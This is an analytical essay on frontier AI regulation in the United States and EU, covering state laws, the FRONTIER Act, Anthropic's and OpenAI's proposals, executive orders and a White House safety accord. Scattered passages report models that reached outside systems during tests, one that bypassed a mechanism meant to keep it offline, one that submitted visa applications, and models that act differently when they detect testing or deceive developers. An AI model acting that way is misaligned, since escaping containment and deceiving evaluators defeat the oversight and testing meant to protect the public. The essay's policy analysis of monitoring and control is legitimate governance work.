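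The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have gone further than California's law by forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban and moved closer to California's law, but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

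Under each law, only the state's attorney general can seek penalties. For a company with annual sales of $50 billion, a $1 million penalty is about ten minutes' revenue. A company could face several penalties at once, and a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity, but the money alone is unlikely to change when the company releases an important model.

Illinois's SB 315 follows the same approach but adds independent audits of large developers. An auditor could compare a company's published framework with its internal records, which outsiders cannot do in California or New York. The usefulness of the audits would depend on what the auditor can see and who chooses the auditor. The history of the 737 MAX shows the danger of letting a company pressure the people who check its work.

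### The executive order against state AI laws

President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025. He argued that different rules in 50 states would burden AI companies and weaken the United States in its competition with other countries. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too onerous. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.

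An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can displace one by statute, as some pending bills would, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The federal government's lawyers would probably argue that a state is regulating commerce outside its borders, or that compulsory disclosure violates a company's freedom of speech.

The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026. In April it joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law, but that law concerned discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring, not the catastrophic risks of frontier models. Despite the order, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in December 2025 and approved the amended version in March 2026.

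Laws like SB 53 may be harder to challenge in court than Colorado's because they mostly require companies to describe precautions that many of them already take. Still, the threat of litigation can influence legislators even if no lawsuit succeeds. A state considering mandatory audits or a power to block releases has to account for years of legal costs and the possible loss of federal money.

### What the laws can stop and what they can only reveal

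The EU can stop a company from selling a dangerous model to Europeans. If the AI Office learned that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it could order the developer to improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. It could act before the release if the evidence were strong enough.

Such an order would work well for a model that people use through an online service, but it would come too late for one whose weights the developer had already published.

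California and New York can penalize a company for concealing a danger or ignoring its own safety framework, but they cannot order it to withdraw a model merely because the model is dangerous. A company that honestly published a high estimate of the risk and followed a framework that allowed that level of risk could release the model without breaking either state's law.

Disclosure can still change what a company does, though this takes time. Customers may choose a safer rival, insurers may raise their prices, and legislators may use the information to write stricter rules. A published framework also lets outsiders notice when a company lowers its standards because a competitor has moved ahead.

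None of these laws gives a government clear power to halt dangerous internal use of a model. The EU's powers are uncertain before a model reaches the market. California's office may receive summaries of the risks from internal use three months apart, but Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for only six weeks before announcing it. State officials could therefore learn about a model's risks from internal use after the public knew it existed.

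## Proposals for mandatory testing and power to block a model

No U.S. federal statute requires safety tests of frontier models or sets out how the government can block the release of one that fails. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and members of both houses of Congress proposed to change this. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in September that members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, links the attention in Congress to autonomous cyberattacks. None of the proposals for binding frontier rules had become law by early December.

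In June, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework and OpenAI (2026) published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. Senators have been negotiating a separate bill, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of its terms. CAISI, in the table, is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

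| | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act | Senate talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer, then an independent evaluator | CAISI | The developer, then a licensed private verifier | In dispute |
| What a bad result can trigger | Fines, or a bar on releasing or using models | Advice and publicity | Advice, or an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent | A blocked release |
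| Deadline | First outside evaluation within six months of the law passing | Before release, within a fixed time | A report at least every six months | No text published |
| Penalties | Fines that rise with global revenue | "Enforceable consequences" | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | No text published |
| State laws | Stay, unless the federal law is at least as strong | Give way on the same risks | Give way on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Give way |

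### What the two companies asked for

In his June essay, Amodei compared frontier models with cars, aircraft and medicines, and proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. The FAA must certify the design of a new type of aircraft before an airline can fly it, although this system failed with the 737 MAX. The framework that Anthropic published alongside the essay is looser, and would let a developer release a model without waiting for anyone's approval.

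The developer would have to test for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, and publish a report on its overall risk every six months. An independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report and the strongest models would publish a review of it. A government agency could step in if the developer skipped any of these steps, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time, or if the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then fine the company, bar it from releasing more models until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

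Anthropic presents its proposal as a set of options and accepts that legislators may prefer to start with something lighter. One option would forbid the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. That would protect companies from arbitrary officials, but it would prevent officials from acting on a danger they knew about if the evaluator had missed it.

Under OpenAI's proposal, the most capable models would have to undergo evaluation by CAISI before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and computing power. The developer would publish the findings and its response. CAISI could recommend precautions but could not approve or block a release. OpenAI argues that several sources of expertise are better than a single gatekeeper. Because following the recommendations would be voluntary, the plan would put pressure on developers mainly through embarrassment and the risk of later lawsuits.

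By September OpenAI was calling for action more urgently. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, asked Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements before it adjourned. He wrote that governments should set shared standards for when development should slow or stop, and that OpenAI now supported some California bills it had previously declined to endorse. But he still offered the June blueprint as the model for a federal law, and that blueprint leaves the release decision with the developer.

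### When tests take longer than the gap between releases

OpenAI's blueprint sets a time limit for each evaluation. If CAISI misses it, even because it lacks staff or hardware, the developer may release the model without penalty. Whether this matters depends on how many models CAISI has to test and how long each test takes.

Suppose five developers each finish a covered model every ten weeks, evenly spaced, so that CAISI receives one every two weeks. If a team needs six weeks to test a model, three teams can keep up. With only two teams, CAISI can finish a model every three weeks on average, and a queue forms.

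If every model must wait for its result before release, the delay grows for as long as the shortage lasts. The 26th model, ready 50 weeks after the first, waits 24 weeks for a free team and gets its result 30 weeks after it was ready. If developers may release after eight weeks, no model has to wait longer than that. But the teams can test only two models in three, so even if they start only evaluations they can finish in time, every third model is soon released without a completed evaluation.

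Real releases are not evenly spaced, which makes the problem worse. If models arrive at random, each test takes *S* weeks and a single team is busy for a fraction *ρ* of its time, the average wait before a test starts is

*Sρ* / (2(1 − *ρ*)).

If each test takes six weeks, a model waits an average of 3 weeks for its test to start when the testing team is busy half the time, 12 weeks when it is busy 80 per cent of the time and 27 weeks at 90 per cent. To keep waits short, a testing agency needs staff who are often idle, which legislators looking for savings may find hard to defend. Rival companies also tend to answer each other's releases, so models are likely to arrive in clusters, which would make the waits longer.

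If models have to wait for testing, a shortage of testers at CAISI costs developers money, so they will lobby for the budget to hire more. They lose nothing from the shortage if models can be released untested. The American drug law of 1938 similarly let a drug go on sale if regulators didn't act within 60 days, but Frances Kelsey could keep restarting the clock when she reviewed thalidomide. A law based on OpenAI's blueprint should say whether CAISI could do the same when a developer's data were poor.

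Testing fewer models would also shorten the queue. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. In the example, if only one release in three needed a full test, a single team could just keep up. But it is hard to identify the important releases before testing them.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan began with a much larger bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which they released as a discussion draft on 4 June. According to ML Strategies, a consultancy, the draft ran to 269 pages, covered frontier models, the workforce, cybersecurity and research, and would have required developers of frontier models to undergo audits by designated private organisations. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called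 the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labour.

In July the two sponsors turned the frontier part into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and its duties grow with company size.

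| Developer | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; report on the risks of internal use every three months |
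| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

An auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, while a verifier licensed by a new under secretary of commerce for AI security assesses whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. California's law has no such check on a lax framework.

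The verifier's work also covers models that the company uses only internally. If a new ability invalidated an earlier assessment, the verifier would have to tell the government within seven days of reaching that conclusion, or refer the case within 72 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. A verifier that knew about Mythos Preview from the start could have warned officials well before Anthropic announced it.

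The verifier reports on a fixed schedule, so developers do not have to wait for a report before releasing a model. A developer that releases a model every ten weeks might put out two or three between reports.

The bill's incident rules are broader than California's. They cover any loss of control over a frontier model, even if no one is hurt, so a model that escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers would probably count. Anthropic's framework, like California's rules, covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and it allows 15 days to report the incident.

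The standard for acceptable risk is more debatable. The FRONTIER Act's test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model could pass if its expected benefits were $20 billion. A verifier would have to estimate both figures, and the developer would have a strong incentive to overstate the benefits.

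The bill also lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, the under secretary could not respond without a new act of Congress. Anthropic's framework suggests adding a test of capabilities later.

### How an emergency order would work

A developer that received a bad assessment would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it planned to do. The verifier would then give an opinion on the plan, and the government would receive both. The bill penalises a company for failing to reply or for misleading officials, but it sets no specific penalty for rejecting the verifier's advice.

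The secretary of commerce could restrict the development, release or internal use of the company's model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. None of the other three proposals gives the government such explicit power over an unreleased model.

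| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for a decision, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 130 | A final order issued on day 40 lapses unless the secretary renews it |

The secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger left no time for it. The secretary could renew a final order every 90 days, with each renewal requiring a new finding based on current facts. Unless it stated otherwise, an order would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by distilling the model into a smaller one.

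A company that defied the order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and individuals who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. For a company with annual sales of $50 billion, the maximum fine is about 7 per cent of daily sales. After 150 days, the fines would total as much as the highest fine the EU could impose on the same company. Prison is probably the stronger deterrent, because it would punish the people who make the decision.

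This power is quick enough for a sudden emergency, but the word "imminent" makes it unclear whether slower threats are covered. A model might substantially help someone build a biological weapon for an attack that could be a year away. The government's lawyers would argue that the danger already exists, and the company's lawyers would argue that it isn't imminent. Anthropic's framework avoids this dispute by requiring only a significant risk of catastrophe.

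### What would happen to state laws

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Supporters say it spares companies from 50 different sets of rules. Opponents fear that Congress will replace the only frontier safety laws the country has with something weaker.

The Great American AI Act draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. According to a document from Trahan's office cited by Roll Call (2026), this would have covered California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on watermarks, and would have "federalized" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act is narrower, displacing only state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but it has no expiry date.

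Its wording could also cause litigation. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in those three areas. California might argue that its law is not new, because it was in force before the federal act. A company would reply that a ban on enforcing laws makes little sense if it applies only to laws that do not yet exist.

The larger problem is that the bill could preempt state laws before its own requirements take effect. It sets no later date for preemption, which would presumably begin when the act became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Even if that licence were issued on the same day as the rules, developers could wait about 18 months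 to hire a verifier, and the first report could come six months after that. A supporter of the bill quoted by Capitol Releases wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, which would solve the problem and require adding only one sentence to the bill.

Under the bill, state attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules. Anthropic wants states to keep a larger role. It opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own framework, and would not let compliance with federal rules shield a company from liability under state law. OpenAI supports preemption once a comprehensive federal law exists, but says states should keep legislating until then.

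### A duty of care in the Senate

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, has been negotiating with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Stan, their bill would create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. It would also let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

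A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. For example, drivers owe one to pedestrians. In the Senate version, companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Such a duty can adapt to new technology better than a list of tests, because the meaning of reasonable care changes as knowledge improves. A precaution that only the most careful developer takes in 2026 may be the legal minimum in 2028, without any new law.

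The drawback is that a developer can't be sure what the duty requires until a regulator or a court decides, perhaps after harm has occurred. As in negligence cases, a judge would have few other developers to compare it with, and in a race they may all skip the same precautions. The power to block a model would partly make up for this, since officials could use it before anyone was hurt.

The negotiators disagreed in September about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. An earlier bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, took that idea furthest. It would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

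Twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, tried to influence the Senate talks in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) on 16 September. They asked for safety standards set by the government instead of the companies, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The last request conflicted with the Senate draft, which would override state AI laws.

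The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would outlaw AI that is far more capable than people, ban systems that have listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. A ban wouldn't make models wait for testing, but the list of traits has to identify a dangerous system before anyone has built one. If the list is too broad, it will cover useful models that are already on sale. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

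### Capture and the cost of entry

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own interests. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for the legislation that Amodei outlined in November, which includes a wait between models. In *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, Stanciuc (2026) makes the related point about OpenAI that companies asking for regulation usually want a particular kind.

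The two companies' proposals give some support to this suspicion. OpenAI accepts compulsory tests but not a regulator that can stop a release. Both companies already publish safety reports and employ staff who can deal with evaluators, so new rules would cost them less than they would cost a rival starting from nothing. Still, a company can gain from a rule that also protects the public. In the two-firm race described earlier, both firms earn more when a rule requires them to be careful. The coalition's letter also shows that consumer and civic groups, which have no models to sell, want stricter rules than OpenAI does.

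Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires the verifier and can presumably replace it, so a verifier that finds too many faults may lose a valuable client. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier that missed serious dangers, but the bill protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes another reason to be thorough. Anthropic's framework has better answers to this conflict of interest, including randomly assigning highly rated evaluators and paying them from a common fund.

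The bill would burden small companies less than the word "licensing" implies. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte quotes a supporter who says the bill lets smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. If a verifier cost $20 million a year, a company that had just reached the top tier would spend $60 million on it over three years, or 0.6 per cent of the $10 billion it had spent on AI development. The bill may be too lenient, because a laboratory could spend $20 billion of investors' money and still avoid outside assessment if its revenue was below $5 billion.

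A rule that delays releases would protect established companies more than one that doesn't. The market leader could keep selling its approved model while a challenger waited for its own to be tested, and a 30-week delay might cost the challenger far more than the test. Legislators who want both competition and testing before release therefore have to pay for enough testers to avoid long waits.

### Favouritism

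An official who can block a model can also use the threat to punish a company or help its rival. Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows why this is a practical concern. The Miami Herald reports that Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March after being labelled a national security threat. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the next day Anthropic disabled both for all customers. Whether or not the order was justified, the episode shows that the government can already, in practice, take a model off the market without a law defining when a model is too dangerous.

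A statute could limit such powers as well as create new ones. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order, tell Congress of any order within three days and defend final orders in court.

These protections have limits. An order that relied on export controls or some other security ground might fall outside the rule. The secretary is a political appointee and could overrule the under secretary's experts. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, so a company could lose 45 days of sales to an order that no judge had examined. The bill also would not force the secretary to act against a company with allies in the White House.

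Anthropic suggests that the agency should have to sue before imposing any remedy, and should hold equally capable models to the same standard. Requiring a lawsuit would make it harder for the agency to abuse its power, but would also slow the government down when a model was dangerous. Anthropic would therefore allow temporary orders in urgent cases, which would expire unless a court upheld them. This seems a better compromise than the FRONTIER Act's, because officials could act just as quickly and a judge would be involved sooner.

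### Tests that may be wrong

Anthropic concedes that there is no mature industry of independent evaluators, and OpenAI wants CAISI to build up its expertise before it takes on compulsory tests. A test's errors would matter much more if it could stop a release. Suppose 5 models in every 100 are dangerous, and a test catches 80 per cent of those but also fails 10 per cent of the safe ones. It would fail about 14 models, only 4 of them dangerous, and pass the other dangerous model.

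Given results like these, a failed test justifies a closer look rather than a permanent ban. A short, renewable order would let officials hold the model back while they run better tests. Models that pass should also remain under scrutiny. The FRONTIER Act provides for this by making assessment continuous and by revoking a verifier's licence if its methods become obsolete.

Some models behave differently when they detect signs of a test. This problem is harder to deal with because more testing of the same kind does not help, so evaluators need other evidence, such as records of how the model behaved during training and in the company's daily work. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access to records, staff and systems, while OpenAI's blueprint centres on an evaluation before public release, with periodic outside assessments of internal use. Lehane also wants the law to require developers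 to monitor their models for behaviour that violates human intent.

Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework, a model that deceives its developer in a test designed to provoke deception does not count as a serious incident. This avoids a large number of reports about deliberate experiments. However, such a test may be the first time anyone sees the deception, so the developer should include it in its regular risk reports.

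### Before and after January

Congress had moved slowly by the autumn. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Cruz had cancelled a Senate committee session, planned for before the August recess, to focus on child safety.

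These bills will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Control of Congress also changes that month. The majority party chooses the committee chairs, who decide which bills get a hearing, so the people Cruz and Obernolte have been bargaining with may soon have more power over the timetable. The FRONTIER Act has a better chance than most bills of surviving the change because three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it. Preemption is the part most likely to be renegotiated, since a majority that wants to keep the state laws could insist on a federal minimum instead.

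To pass a law, the new Congress will still need the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* notes that President Trump's June executive order expressly rejected compulsory licensing and approval before release. He might accept a law based on audits and emergency orders but reject one that required a licence for every model. Most Senate bills also need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, so whichever party has the majority will probably need support from the other.

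## Ways to make and revise rules faster

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and eight weeks later President Trump signed an executive order on testing such models, much faster than Congress could have acted. Executive orders and signed pledges avoid most of the delays of passing a law because neither needs a vote. Legislators can also write statutes that officials can update on their own. Each of these shortcuts skips a step that had some purpose, such as public consultation or review by a judge.

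| Date | Step | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2026 | Trump cancels the signing of a first version | 44 |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs the order | 56 |
| 1 August 2026 | Deadline for a testing framework, which officials meet | 116 |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign a safety accord | 175 |
| 15 October 2026 | A White House task force adopts its charter | 191 |
| 3 December 2026 | The task force announces the accord's first deadlines | 240 |
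| 31 December 2026 | Companies are due to have hired outside auditors | 268 |
| 31 January 2027 | Companies are due to have minimum standards for their controls | 299 |

Anthropic's staff had been using the model for six weeks before the announcement, so counting from first use adds 42 days to each figure. Even so, the order came quickly. At the doubling rate METR reported in November, time horizons grow by about 40 per cent in eight weeks, compared with a hundredfold in two years.

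### What the order asked for

*Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump cancelled the first signing of the order because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The draft would have given the government access to new models for up to 90 days before their release to selected partners. The signed version allows up to 30 days. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says some in the industry wanted 14.

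*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, counts this period back from the day a developer releases the model to "trusted partners", who get it early to strengthen critical infrastructure. News reports described the period as 30 days before public release, which might come much later. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of their skill at cyberattacks. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

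Taking part is voluntary. *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) collects reactions from experts at the Atlantic Council, a think tank. One warns that a developer could easily rush a model to market instead of waiting for officials. Another points out that if Washington's fastest response took about 60 days, a 30-day window may be too short for institutions that are already slow to repair their systems. The government also lacked staff for the work. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the Tech Force, a federal programme launched in December 2025 to recruit cyber specialists, had hired only ten people by late May.

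A president can revoke an executive order as easily as sign one. Trump repealed many of Joe Biden's AI policies within hours of returning to office in January 2025. The government then abandoned a proposed rule that would have made developers of the most advanced models report their safety test results and security measures. Winter and Bullock (2026) estimate in *Radical Optionality* that the rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months, and say that none of those companies objected to the basic idea. If the rule had survived, officials might have learned of Mythos Preview's abilities before the public did.

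### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary testing arrangements. They met the deadline but would not disclose what they had designed, Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). On 4 August, officials briefed more than ten companies at the White House. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the government had still not published the document.

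Outsiders know about the framework largely through leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the framework, developers should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and their own staff would have limited access to a model while officials examine it. This would be a rare restriction on internal use, but it would begin only after the company had done most of its work on the model and perhaps used it for months.

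Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the framework exempts open models. This spares small developers some trouble, but nobody can recall an open model after release. The exemption also covers the Chinese models that most worry Washington, though their developers would probably not have submitted them voluntarily anyway.

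Some secrecy is justified, because a developer that knew the exact test could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a list of the dangerous skills might help attackers. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat rival companies alike. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups on the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had mostly missed the preview. Hospitals and utilities would also have to act on assessments they could not verify. The government could publish its definitions, procedures and deadlines while keeping the tests themselves secret, as an exam board does with its syllabus and questions.

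### The September accord

By September three leading developers had disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and the president of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

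1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". In Gan's model of the race, an accord like this doesn't slow the firms down, though it reduces the danger if audits make them do more safety research.

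The text does not define an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a firm could help design a developer's controls and then assess them, or agree to examine so little that a favourable report would mean nothing. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would gain from stricter qualifications for auditors, but the 737 MAX crashes support the criticism.

A task force of senior officials, chaired by the director of national intelligence, oversees the accord. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force told companies in October to report rogue behaviour by their models and fix it at once, after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. Its charter gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. One member is building a system for companies to report hacks and other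 incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The January deadline for board committees is even less firm. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House says the companies "will aim to" have the committees meet by then.

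The government had a signed promise within six months of Mythos Preview's announcement, but after eight months it still had no federal safety requirement it could enforce against a company that broke the promise.

### The case for pledges, and how companies have kept them

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defends soft law in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Governments and companies can try out a non-binding guideline, apply it across borders and drop it if it fails. Waiting for a statute can mean having no rules in the meantime. When nanotechnology was new, some people insisted that only binding law could govern it, but 15 years later the United States still had no statute specific to it.

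Soft law works best when someone can punish those who ignore it. Leading scientific journals, for example, refuse to publish stem cell research that breaks agreed standards. Insurers can decline to cover a careless company, and courts can hold a company liable for ignoring a principle its industry has accepted. The accord may therefore matter more in court than at the White House. If all six signatories hire outside auditors, a judge in a negligence case could ask why a seventh developer did not.

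Marchant concedes that guidelines are harder to establish when following them reduces profits, as running longer safety tests can. Marchant and a colleague also examined 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they delivered what they promised. This is evidence that the programmes were weakly designed, but it doesn't show that companies broke their promises, since a company can keep its word without anyone checking.

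The AI companies' record is hard to judge because many of their promises are vague. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) summarises the voluntary commitments that seven companies made to Biden's White House in July 2023. The companies promised to test their systems for security, partly with independent experts, and to invest in cybersecurity. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both these commitments and the 2026 accord.

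*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six signatories had already adopted several of the accord's practices, so earlier promises were not empty. But OpenAI disclosed that the model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. This did not necessarily break the 2023 pledge, because OpenAI had promised to test and invest, not to succeed. The new deadlines are a fairer test because they commit each company to a specific step, hiring an auditor by January.

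### Broad duties and detailed codes

A statute goes out of date more slowly if it states a general duty and leaves the methods to a code. The EU did this with the AI Act and its Code of Practice, so if a better test appears, experts can revise the Code without amending the Act.

The weakness of this approach is that the details may not be finished on time. The late Code of Practice did little harm because the duties began on schedule anyway, but the unfinished standards for high-risk systems led the EU to postpone the duties. A company with employees on a drafting committee can benefit from such a delay, so a law should not extend the deadline automatically. The AI Act handles general-purpose models better, because the Commission may write common rules itself if a code is late or inadequate.

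A broad duty also takes political decisions, such as how much risk the public should bear, away from elected politicians. Under the Code, developers propose an acceptable level of risk and officials decide whether to challenge it. Parliament could keep more control by setting that level in the statute and leaving only the measurements to experts.

### Definitions that officials can change

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, shows the risk of writing a fixed definition into statute. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, R1. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have needed a new act to change the threshold, whereas a regulator could have amended its own rules much sooner.

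If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a compute threshold left unchanged for *R* years will be too high by a factor of 2^*R*, which is twofold after one year and eightfold after three. Letting officials change the threshold once a year would keep the error small, provided they used that power. As of April 2026, the European Commission had not promised to do so.

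The definition in an early version of SB 1047 was easier to update. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the cost figure to reassure start-ups that the law would never apply to them. Legislators could also reassure them by fixing the minimum size of a covered company in the statute and letting officials adjust only the technical test.

American courts make this kind of delegation risky. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic and political significance. A company could sue, arguing that regulating a new class of AI models is such a matter, and the lawsuit could delay a change for years even if officials had made it in a few months. A statute that expressly allowed the agency to move the threshold between two stated limits would be easier to defend. Congress could save more time by letting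 the agency skip public consultation, but outsiders would have no chance to point out a mistake before the rule took effect.

### Triggers and expiry dates

Legislators can put if-then commitments into law, for example by requiring military-grade protection for the weights of any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. This lets them debate the precaution before any company has a valuable product at stake. Once a model reaches that level, the only remaining delay is the time it takes to test the model.

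A rule that requires a precaution only when a test finds a dangerous ability does nothing if the test comes late or misses the ability. A developer that runs its own tests also has a reason not to test thoroughly. A statute can reverse this incentive by requiring the precaution for every model above a certain size unless the developer proves that the model lacks the ability. Some harmless models will then be subject to the precaution until their developers provide that proof.

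A sunset clause makes a rule lapse on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, which forces them to reconsider it. Such a clause is dangerous where legislation is hard to pass. Winter and Bullock note that in 2023 Congress passed only 27 bills that became law. A safety requirement could expire because an unrelated dispute delayed its renewal, and opponents could end it just by blocking the renewal. Sunset clauses therefore suit restrictions that officials impose in a hurry, such as the 90-day orders in the FRONTIER Act, better than basic duties such as incident reporting.

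A review clause is safer but weaker, because it requires officials to examine a rule but not to change it. The EU AI Act has several such clauses, but none lets officials alter the Act's basic choice to regulate models instead of companies.

### Emergency powers that already exist

The government can act fastest by using a power it already holds. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order that described testing as voluntary, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that at the end of June OpenAI also limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request. Officials sometimes had to approve access case by case.

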